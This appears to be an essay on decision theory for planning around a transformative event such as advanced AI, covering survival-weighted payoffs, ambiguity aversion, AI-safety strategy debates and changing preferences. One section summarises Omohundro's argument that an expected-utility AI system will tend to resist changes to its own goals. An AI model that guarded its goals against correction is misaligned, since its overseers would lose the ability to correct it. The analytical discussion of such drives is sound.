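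Halevy's model can extend the argument to ageing, but only under strong conditions. Death rates rise with age, so her expected risk falls only if what she learns about her own robustness outweighs the effect of getting older. If her death rate doubles every eight years and her uncertainty about it has the exponential shape above, she would have to start out expecting a yearly risk of nearly 9%, which is more than a healthy woman of 40 has reason to expect. Her risk of dying from ordinary causes should therefore still rise as she plans further ahead. The falling rate applies better to dangers she knows little about, such as the risk that nobody will honour a promise made before the event.

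### Is it worth waiting to find out?

If a choice can't be reversed, she may do better to wait until she knows more about s. Suppose she could sell her parents' old house and lock the money away until after the event. She values the house at 10, and the money would add 22 to V. If s is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, selling now has an expected value of 0.5 × 22 − 10 = 1, so it seems slightly better than keeping the house.

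But suppose that in a year she will know which figure is right. She can then sell only if s is 0.9, and waiting is worth

0.5 × (0.9 × 22 − 10) = 4.9

So she should wait, even though selling now looks better than never selling. Even if there is a 10% chance that the event comes during the year and she misses her opportunity, waiting is still worth 4.4.

The information has value only because it could change what she does. If s were either 0.9 or 0.6, she would sell in both cases and might as well sell now. If she could buy the house back at no loss, she could also sell now and reverse the sale later. For the same reason, Bostrom's agent does better by testing a system before launch than by fixing the launch date in advance.

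But waiting can be irreversible too. A woman who puts off deciding about a child for five years may no longer be able to have one. Or suppose she is considering training for AI safety work, and the training is useful only if she starts this year. It costs 1 this year and 4 later, and will be worth 10 if the danger turns out to be real, which has a 50% chance. If she had to commit to all of it now, its expected value would be 0.5 × 10 − 5 = 0. If she can start now and drop out next year on learning that the danger isn't real, its expected value is 0.5 × (10 − 4) − 1 = 2. In this case, the prospect of learning more is a reason to act sooner.

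In environmental policy too, the economists Lawrence Summers and Richard Zeckhauser found in *Policymaking for Posterity* (2008) that greater uncertainty about future damage may raise or lower the best amount of action now when people will learn more later. "We don't know enough yet" is therefore an incomplete argument for delay. An expected value maximiser also has to ask which options will be gone by the time she knows enough.

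### Should she dislike unknown odds?

An expected value maximiser treats a 50% chance the same whether it comes from a fair coin or from averaging two conflicting forecasts. Many people don't. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns of 100 balls each. The first holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the second holds an unknown mixture of the two colours. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. No single probability can explain this, because a person would have to think that red and black are each less than 50% likely in the second urn, and the two probabilities must add up to 100%. Economists call this preference *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of unknown probabilities that goes beyond any dislike of risk.

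Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a decision rule for this case in 1989. The agent calculates the expected utility of each act under every probability she considers reasonable, then judges the act by the lowest result. Suppose saving would add 2 to V but reduce the 40-year-old woman's utility now by 0.8, and she thinks her chance of survival, s, could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Saving gives her an expected gain of 0.2 if s is 0.5, the average of that range, but an expected loss of 0.6 if s is 0.1. Under this rule, she should therefore spend the money.

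There is a good case for such a rule. A person with almost no evidence about s has to invent a number to maximise expected value, and the precise answer can hide how little she knows. The rule is also consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which concerns gambles whose probabilities are given. Showing that a rational agent must have a single probability for everything requires further assumptions, which people who prefer the known urn reject. And someone who chooses an act that does tolerably well under every forecast is protected if the forecaster she trusts most is badly wrong.

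But the rule depends heavily on the lowest value of s she is willing to consider. If that value is 0.1, saving has to add more than 8 to V to justify giving up 0.8 now. If it is 0.01, saving has to add more than 80. If she can't rule out zero, no later payoff can justify giving up anything now. So she still has to rely on an invented number, which is what she set out to avoid.

Howard Raiffa also replied to Ellsberg that a person betting on the mystery urn can toss a fair coin to choose her colour, which gives her exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever the mixture. If the prize is the same either way, it is hard to see why she should pay extra for the known urn.

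Some caution about unknown odds makes sense without any new rule. Someone who offers a bet on a mystery urn may have filled it in their own favour. A person who doesn't know s may soon learn more, which gives her a reason to avoid choices she can't undo. An expected value maximiser can take account of both. A person who still dislikes the unknown odds after doing so isn't maximising expected value, and she should at least notice how much she is giving up.

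### How convenient assumptions pile up

Planning for the worlds in which one survives can easily turn into planning for the worlds in which one's plan works. Yudkowsky's April 2022 post announcing a "Death With Dignity" strategy for his institute was partly a warning about this. Some readers wondered how serious he was, because the post was dated April Fool's Day. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply posted soon afterwards, treats most of it as sincere, because its author had heard him make the same points at other times.

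Yudkowsky thought that AI would almost certainly kill everyone. He worried that people facing such odds retreat into "comfortable improbabilities", unlikely assumptions under which their own plans would succeed. A commenter on the reply remembered him saying that a person can get away with making such an assumption about once.

Suppose a researcher's plan works only if AI is easy to control, the event comes late, governments cooperate, and other laboratories adopt the method. If each condition has a 30% chance and they are independent, all four hold in 0.8% of cases. A plan that raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points in those cases adds only 0.16 points overall. A modest plan that adds half a point in every case adds three times as much overall.

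The researcher's plan is still a poor one after weighting by survival. If each of its four assumptions holds in 80% of the worlds where humanity survives, and they are independent within those worlds, all four hold in only 41% of them. Ten such assumptions would all hold in 11%. An assumption is safe to plan on only if survival is nearly impossible without it, and few assumptions meet that test. The reply similarly distinguishes comfortable improbabilities from things that *have* to work if humanity is to avoid extinction. Its author thinks it is reasonable to work on the latter even if the rest of what is needed will probably never arrive.

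Yudkowsky proposed that people stop hoping for success and try to improve the *log odds* of survival, the logarithm of the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying. He wanted to keep them motivated when "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%". On this scale, doubling any tiny chance counts as about the same sizeable gain. The scale is safe to use for a single overall probability, since anything that raises the chance raises its log odds. But an agent who is unsure which world she is in shouldn't average log odds across worlds. Going from 1% to 2% adds 0.70, while going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04. She would therefore value a percentage point of survival 18 times as much in the nearly hopeless world, even though the two points are worth the same if V is the same in both worlds.

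The reply's author found "dying with dignity" depressing and preferred a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly can "play to her outs" by working out which lucky draws could still win the game and playing as though one will come. He thought people might have to spend most of their time looking for outs, and he didn't mean that they should bet on one clever scheme.

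Commenters objected that a card player knows what is in her deck, but nobody knows all of humanity's outs, meaning the ways it might survive. A person who plays to the few outs she can think of may ruin others she hasn't noticed. One out may be that things are less bad than she believes, in which case ordinary sensible play is better than almost any desperate gamble. Another commenter pictured a hundred people playing to different outs and getting in one another's way. The author answered that a lack of motivation was the bigger danger, and mentioned a leading researcher discouraged by hearing that every plan would fail.

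The point about being mistaken is the most important one for someone who doesn't know s. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* gives her one reason to take it seriously, because it says that the near-certainty of doom in Yudkowsky's post was wrong and that the post owed its influence more to his reputation than to its arguments. Suppose she is 80% sure the pessimists are right. If they are, a desperate gamble would raise the chance of survival from zero to 5%. If they are wrong, it would lower the chance from 60% to 30%. On average, the gamble gains 0.8 × 5 = 4 percentage points and loses 0.2 × 30 = 6, so she should refuse it even though she thinks the pessimists are probably right.

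## What if the agent's preferences change before the payoff arrives?

So far, we have assumed that the woman who works for the payoff at 40 will want the same things when she collects it. But both twenty years and a transformative event can change what a person wants. In the formula u + s × V, V is the value of later life to the agent. If her preferences change, V could mean its value by her present preferences or by her later ones, and these values may differ greatly.

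An agent whose payoff arrives only after a transformative event faces four difficulties. Her later self may want different things. She may have no way of knowing what life after the event will be like for her. Her later self may have so little in common with her that she hardly counts the payoff as her own. And working for the payoff may itself change what she wants.

Learning new facts can change an agent's plans without changing her underlying preferences. If she is saving for a sailing boat and then finds out that she gets seasick, she will drop the plan. She wanted the boat for pleasant afternoons, which she still wants, so her present self would agree with the decision.

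### When the later self wants other things

Derek Parfit's best-known example of changing values (1984) is a young Russian nobleman, whom *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) calls Pyotr. Pyotr is a socialist who will inherit vast estates when his father dies, and he wants to give the land to the peasants who farm it. He has watched other young socialists lose their ideals and fears that he will too. So he signs a document that will transfer the land to the peasants and that only his wife, Anna, can cancel. He makes her promise not to cancel it, even if he asks her to. Years later, he has become bourgeois, and when his father dies he asks Anna to cancel the document.

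Parfit thought that Anna should refuse. The recipient of a promise can normally release the person who made it. According to Parfit, the older man can't do so because, in an ethically important sense, he is not the person to whom she made the promise.

An expected value maximiser doesn't need this explanation to justify signing the document. The young man decides by his present utilities, and the transfer is worth just as much by those utilities even if he later regrets it.

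Suppose the woman of 40 is saving so that she can help people who lose their livelihoods in the event. Her savings are worth 100 to her present self if she still wants to help when the time comes, which has a 0.4 chance. If her preferences have changed, she will spend the money on herself, which her present self values at only 20. If she survives, the savings have an expected worth of

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52

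A trust that forced her later self to help would raise this from 52 to 100, so it is worth up to 48 units. If her will would make the same gift when she died, the trust makes a difference only if she survives. With a 0.75 chance of surviving, she should give up at most 0.75 × 48 = 36 units today to set it up.

Binding makes much less sense for many ordinary desires. Pettigrew imagines Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. Erik would love such a trip now but probably won't at ninety. He has no reason to pay for it, let alone to force his ninety-year-old self to go.

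*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) explains the difference by noting that some desires are conditional on their own persistence, meaning that the person wants the thing only if he will still want it when he gets it. Erik's wish for rollercoasters is like this. Ideals don't have this condition, so someone whose ideal is honesty wants to be honest in later life even if he has stopped caring about honesty by then. Pyotr's wish for the peasants and the woman's wish to help are both ideals.

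### Which life is better for the person who leads it?

A self-regarding agent also has to compare lives in which it would have different preferences. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, considers someone who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. He argues that she should judge each life by how she would feel about it while leading it, not by how she would have felt about it if she had never led it.

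Bykvist's view can overrule a preference that the person would have whichever option he chose. Suppose a man is deciding whether to emigrate, and his ratings match one of Bykvist's sets of numbers. If he stays, he will rate his life at home at 0 and the life abroad at −2. If he leaves, he will rate his life abroad at 6 and the life at home at 8. He will prefer home either way, but on Bykvist's view he is better off abroad, because he would like his life there and would be indifferent to his life at home.

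A person who had learned to love servitude might pass this test. Bykvist guards against such cases by assuming that all the preferences in his examples are rational, autonomous and authentic. He also assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life, so he can set aside conflicts between earlier and later attitudes. The woman of 40 can't set them aside, because she has to choose now and may later give up what she currently wants.

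### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew came to the problem through his own long indecision about adopting a child. In a 2021 blog post, he describes himself as a collective of selves with different values. He raises the same question about emigration, asking whether an emigrant should go by his current values or by those he can expect to have in the new country.

His answer is to take a weighted average of the utilities of the person's past, present and future selves:

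EU(a) = Σ Pₐ(o) × [Σᵢ αᵢ(o) × Uᵢ(o)]

Each outcome o includes both what happens in the world and how the agent's preferences develop. Uᵢ(o) is the utility that the agent's self at time i assigns to o, and αᵢ(o) is that self's weight in o. The weights in each outcome add up to 1. If the present self has all the weight, the rule becomes ordinary expected utility.

The probabilities Pₐ(o) are the agent's present ones. Pettigrew's reason is that all the selves aim to believe what is true, so none of them can complain if the agent uses its best current estimate. But their values can differ, so a later self could complain if the agent ignored that self's utilities. The rule also needs a single scale for the utilities of every self, and some philosophers deny that one exists.

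One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or a conservation officer. Police work demands more conformity than she likes, but studies suggest that people's values shift to fit their jobs. Suppose she, now and in the past, gives life as a police officer a utility of 2. If she joins the police, her later self will give it 18. She gives life as a conservation officer 6 at every stage. If α is the weight of her later self in the police, joining is worth

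(1 − α) × 2 + α × 18

which is more than 6 if α is above one quarter.

The main objection is that nothing in the rule determines α. Pettigrew shows that the obvious choice, giving every self the same weight, has ugly results. Suppose an activist has one past, one present and one future self. If she fights oppression in her society, all three value the outcome at 6. If she instead trains herself to like the oppression, her past and present selves value that outcome at 2. With equal weights, she should train herself to like it if her future self would value that outcome at more than 14.

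Pettigrew therefore thinks it is often reasonable to give more weight to the present self and to selves whose values are close to its own, at least on matters that bear on the decision. He doesn't claim that rationality requires this. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the rule then gives little practical guidance. In the book, Fernando can commit 10% of his pension to effective charities, knowing that when he retires he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should commit the money. In Burri's reversed case, Fernanda wants the portraits now but will want to give to charity when she retires. If closeness to the present self decides the weights, she should commit the money to portraits.

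Burri thinks it is at least reasonable for Fernanda to give more weight to her later self, because her later values are morally better. Pettigrew's rule is compatible with this reason for choosing a weight, and with almost any other. So the woman of 40 can't decide from the rule alone whether to set up her trust, but she can use it to see how much the decision depends on the weight she gives her later self.

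### What can the later self say against being bound?

The trust was worth up to 48 only because the calculation left out the woman's later preferences. Suppose that if she changes, her later self will value spending the money freely at 100 and having the trust give it away at 10. If her present and later selves have equal weight, then in the cases where she changes, the trust is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55 and going without it is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 60, so she shouldn't set up the trust even if it costs nothing.

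If her present self has two-thirds of the weight, the trust is worth 70 and the other option about 47, a difference of about 23. There is a 0.6 chance that she changes, so binding is worth up to 14 if she survives. The two options are equal when her present self has about 53% of the weight.

Her later self objects that she has to live with an arrangement nobody asked her about. She will also know things that her younger self could only guess. If the event brings plenty for everyone, for example, a fund for the unemployed does no good, and a trust with rigid terms would waste the money. Her younger self can partly answer this objection by committing to the aim and leaving the means open. Pyotr gave his wife the power to cancel the transfer so that she could respond to unforeseen events, though Anna's values could change as well.

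The complaint is strongest if the trust leaves the later self in need. A woman whose wages have stopped, and who can't pay her rent because she put her savings in the trust twenty years earlier, has a serious grievance against her younger self. Her case is weaker if she has enough to live on, partly because the money wouldn't exist if her younger self hadn't gone without. Pettigrew argues that someone who benefits from another person's sacrifices can be obliged to give some weight to that person's values, and that a later self can owe the same to an earlier one.

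With fixed weights, the later self gets her way if she wants the money badly enough. If she valued free use of it at 1,000, free use would win by about 347 to 70 even if her present self had two-thirds of the weight. Pettigrew thinks this result is wrong in Fernando's case. He avoids it by giving a self less weight the further its utilities are from the present ones, so that a later self can't win just by having more extreme wishes. But this gives her the least weight when she has the most to lose. That seems acceptable when the aim is impartial, because her loss is other people's gain. It is harder to defend when only the later self could benefit, as with Erik at the theme park.

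### Can the agent know what the payoff will be like?

Even if the woman gave her later self's preferences full weight, she might not know what they would be. The philosopher L. A. Paul made this problem prominent in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. As Bykvist explains, Paul asks which self to consult when a choice changes the chooser, and she also points out that some outcomes are unlike anything the chooser has experienced.

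Paul's argument about unfamiliar outcomes starts from the claim that a person has to know how much she values each outcome to choose by expected utility. How much she values being a parent depends partly on what it is like for her, and she can't know that until she has a child, so she can't choose in the usual way. The same goes for tasting durian, a fruit some people love and others can't stand, though that choice matters much less.

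Pettigrew points out that the argument applies only if utilities are facts about a person's mind that she has to know before she can choose. On the von Neumann–Morgenstern approach, where utilities come from preferences, someone who already prefers to adopt a child, or prefers not to, can choose without knowing what parenthood is like. But many people hope that expected utility will help them form a preference, and the argument still applies to them.

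Paul proposes deciding by whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. Pettigrew replies that this ignores most of what matters, such as the moral value of adopting and its effect on one's other plans. A person could avoid the problem just as well by considering only the moral value, or by leaving out only the part she can't know.

He and several other philosophers prefer to treat a person's utilities as one more thing about which she can be uncertain. Suppose that parenthood is worth 10 to 10% of parents, 3 to 60% and −12 to 30%. If a prospective parent has no other evidence about which group she would join, becoming a parent has an expected utility of

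0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

If staying childless is worth 0 to her, she shouldn't adopt. If it is worth −2, she should.

Paul objects that such a decision isn't authentic, because the woman has let statistics about strangers replace her own point of view. Pettigrew answers that she consults other parents to learn *her own* utilities, just as she might ask other people about a restaurant, which is different from letting the majority decide what she ought to value. The philosopher Sarah Moss also objects that rational decisions must rest on probabilities that amount to knowledge, and statistics about other parents may fall short of that. But not adopting is also a choice, and the woman has no better knowledge of how she would feel at 60 if she had stayed childless.

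An expected value maximiser can therefore still choose despite this argument, but her estimates may be poor for a transformative event. A prospective parent can ask parents what it is like, and someone considering emigrating can ask people who left ten years ago. But nobody has lived for decades in a world with superintelligence, so the woman of 40 can't ask anyone how people like her find it. She has to spread her probabilities more widely, which gives her more reason to prefer payoffs that she can adapt later.

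### What if the later self is barely the same person?

Most people prefer a treat today to the same treat next year. The risk of death explains only a little of this. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who would rather have one block of chocolate today than two in a week, although he enjoys each block equally. If the risk of death were the only reason, he would have to think he was at least 50% likely to die within the week.

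Parfit offered another reason, which is that a person shares many memories, beliefs, hopes and traits with her self of next month but far fewer with her self of forty years from now. He called the strength of these links *connectedness*, and thought a person may reasonably care less about a weakly connected later self, just as she cares less about a stranger than about a close friend.

Write κ (the Greek letter kappa) for how much she cares about the later self compared with her present one. The post-event payoff then contributes

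s × κ × V

If s is 0.75, κ is 0.5 and V is 100, the payoff contributes 0.75 × 0.5 × 100 = 37.5 to the agent's expected value. She should give up one unit now only for more than 1/(0.75 × 0.5) = 2.67 units later, compared with 1.33 if she cared equally about both selves (κ = 1).

The discount s is the probability that the woman survives to receive the payoff, while κ measures how much she cares about the person she will be by then. Wearing a seat belt raises s but doesn't change κ. If she neglects her pension because she will probably be dead, she risks being poor in old age, but she has given her later self's interests full weight. If she neglects it because κ is low, she knowingly leaves her later self poor. Should she feel obliged to help a stranger in that position, she should hesitate to put her later self there, even if that self seems like a stranger to her.

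Like s, κ cancels out when she compares two payoffs that go to the same later self at the same time. It doesn't apply to impartial payoffs. Someone who wants the peasants to have land needn't care how much she will have changed by the time they get it.

### Is it rational to care less about later benefits?

The argument against pure time preference is at least as old as Plato. In the *Protagoras*, Socrates compares distant pleasures to objects that look small because they are far away. A wise person measures them and ignores the illusion. Preferring a smaller pleasure merely because it comes sooner is like paying extra to get a £10 note from someone's right hand instead of their left. Meghan Sullivan's *Time Biases* (2018) defends a modern version of the argument, which says that rational preferences shouldn't depend on arbitrary differences and that distance in time is an arbitrary difference.

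Connectedness escapes this objection, because someone who discounts for it cares about how much she shares with her later self, not about the date. But in 2018 Arif Ahmed found a different problem, which Pettigrew sets out. Discounting for connectedness can lead someone to reverse her plans merely because time has passed. This never happens if she discounts by the same percentage for every year of delay, at every age, so that her discount over t years is β^t with β fixed. Connectedness, however, drops fast at first and then slowly. A person forgets within minutes that she scratched her nose, but she may remember for years hearing that a friend is expecting a baby.

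Suppose that at any age, the woman's connectedness to her self one year ahead is 60%, to her self ten years ahead 50%, and to her self eleven years ahead 48%. She is due to receive 100 units in ten years, which are worth 0.50 × 100 = 50 to her now. Someone offers her 105 units in eleven years instead, and she accepts because they are worth 0.48 × 105 = 50.4. Ten years later, the 105 units are a year away and worth 63 to her, so she swaps them for 64 units at once, on the day she would have received 100.

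In the earlier case, where the risk of death was unknown, surviving ten years gave the woman evidence that made her keep to her plan. Here she learns nothing that would stop her from changing it. Ahmed concludes that discounting by connectedness is irrational.

Pettigrew rejects this conclusion. He first denies that a rational person has to discount in the same way at every age. On the day her first child is born, someone may be much more closely connected to the next day than she would be on an uneventful Tuesday. He admits that this won't always help, since some people's days are all much alike. His main reply is that being open to exploitation doesn't make a person irrational. She may never meet anyone who makes those particular offers. And if her preferences really have changed, there is no neutral standpoint from which to say that other preferences would have served her better in every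 choice. He gives the example of someone who pays for a ticket to one musical in the morning and pays again in the afternoon to swap it for a ticket to another.

This is a good defence of the theatregoer, whose morning and afternoon selves disagree about which show is better. It is less convincing for the woman who ends up with 64 units, because all her selves agree that 100 units on that day would have been better. The offers are also plausible, since anyone who can dip into her savings faces a similar choice every year.

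Socrates' argument counts against a person who discounts at a steady 1% a year just because benefits come later, though she will keep to her plans, while Ahmed's counts against a person who discounts for connectedness, though she has a better reason for caring less. Neither argument shows that either person must value the year 3000 as highly as next year. But in Bostrom's simplest model, even a steady 1% discount sharply lowers the launch risk a person should accept, so she should be clear about whether she endorses the discount or merely feels it. If she discounts for connectedness, she has reason to make long-term plans that her later selves can't easily undo.

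### When the effort changes the agent

Aneri's job would change her values, and working towards a transformative event could change an agent's values too. Someone who spends fifteen years building a fortune to give away may come to enjoy being rich. Salamon, who put off having a child for her work on AI safety, found it hard to care about anything for a time. In each case the effort may raise the payoff while lowering the chance that the agent will still want it or use it as intended.

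An agent whose judgement improves can also come to value a payoff less. Pettigrew describes a novelist, Cheragh, who knows that writing her great novel will raise her literary standards. If she writes it, the book will meet her present standards but not her new ones, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. She should write the book according to her present preferences, but perhaps not according to Bykvist's test.

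Asking whether one will be glad afterwards may not settle such questions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended a similar test for *nudges*, small changes in how someone presents a choice that steer people without forbidding anything. On his test, a nudge is acceptable if the people it steers approve. But as Pettigrew reports in his later work on nudges, Paul and Sunstein noticed in 2019 that the test often seems to go wrong when a nudge changes people's values, because they may approve only as a result of the change.

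Pettigrew describes a woman, Deborah, with a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. The danger will pass in three months. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love her child too much to exchange that child for any other, so she can predict that she will be glad she didn't wait. She clearly ought to wait anyway. The woman of 40 should be equally wary of giving up her friendships on the grounds that she will be glad of it once the event has made her rich, because anyone who has spent twenty years caring mainly about wealth may well feel that way.

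### When should an agent guard its goals?

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system that maximises expected utility will usually try to stop anyone from changing its preferences, because it judges the change by the preferences it has now. Suppose it loves books, and a change would make it enjoy burning them. The change would lead to a future with fewer books, and the system gives no weight now to the enjoyment it would get from burning them. The same argument applies to a person who takes precautions against the preferences he may have in middle age.

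A maximiser resists a change in its preferences only to the extent that the change is bad by its present preferences. Suppose a woman in her present job can give 100 units to charity over her career. A better-paid job would let her give 200 but has a 40% chance of turning her into someone who gives nothing. The new job has an expected value of 0.6 × 200 = 120 units, so she should take it. If the chance of that change were above 50%, she should refuse. If she could commit now to giving the first 100 units whatever happened, the new job would be worth 100 + 0.6 × 100 = 160.

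The agent may also want to change. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. Spending time with a more light-hearted friend would gradually change him, so his present preferences give him some reason to do it. Similarly, someone who wants to do what is right, but suspects she is wrong about what that is, should welcome a change she expects to improve her judgement. If she instead valued keeping her present opinions, she would resist it.

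Omohundro described further exceptions. A system might change its preferences to make a threat believable, for example by coming to value revenge even when revenge harms its other goals. It might drop some of its preferences if storing them used too many resources. And some agents have preferences about their own preferences, as Giang does.

An agent doesn't need to protect a desire that is conditional on its own persistence. If Erik wants to ride rollercoasters only for as long as he likes them, then by his present preferences he loses nothing if he stops liking them, unless he has already paid for the trip. An agent that resisted every change in its tastes would waste effort it could spend on its ideals.

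### Which payoffs lose the most?

The woman of 40 loses most on specific goods that she pays for in advance. Suppose she can buy a lifetime place in a mountain village where she hopes to live after the event. It will be worth 100 to her if she still wants to live there and 10 if she doesn't. With a 0.6 chance that her preferences change, its expected value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46, given that she survives. At s = 0.75, the place must therefore be worth at least 2.9 units to her if she still wants it for each unit of present pleasure she gives up, more than twice as much as if her preferences were certain to hold.

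She can avoid most of this loss by keeping the money. If equally good places, in the village or elsewhere, cost a fifth more after the event, the same money will buy her only about 83 units' worth, but of something she then wants. She should pay in advance only if the chance that she changes is below about 19%. Health, the ability to learn and a broad education, like money, serve many different aims. Such general resources aren't completely safe, though, because a later self who wants nothing that money can buy gets nothing from savings, even if they keep their value. But even with a 20% chance of that, the money is worth 0.8 × 83, or about 67, which is well above 46.

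Impartial aims keep their full value when the agent's preferences change, because people who receive help benefit whether or not the giver still cares about them. But the agent may no longer act on those aims. Suppose a donor can give 100 units of help today or save the money to give after the event. If there is a 0.4 chance that she will still want to give, and others get nothing if she doesn't, the savings must grow two and a half times to do as much good in expectation. Over twenty years, that takes a return of about 4.7% a year, and a lower return favours giving now. She needs this higher return only if she keeps the right to change her mind, which she could give up by putting the money in a binding trust.
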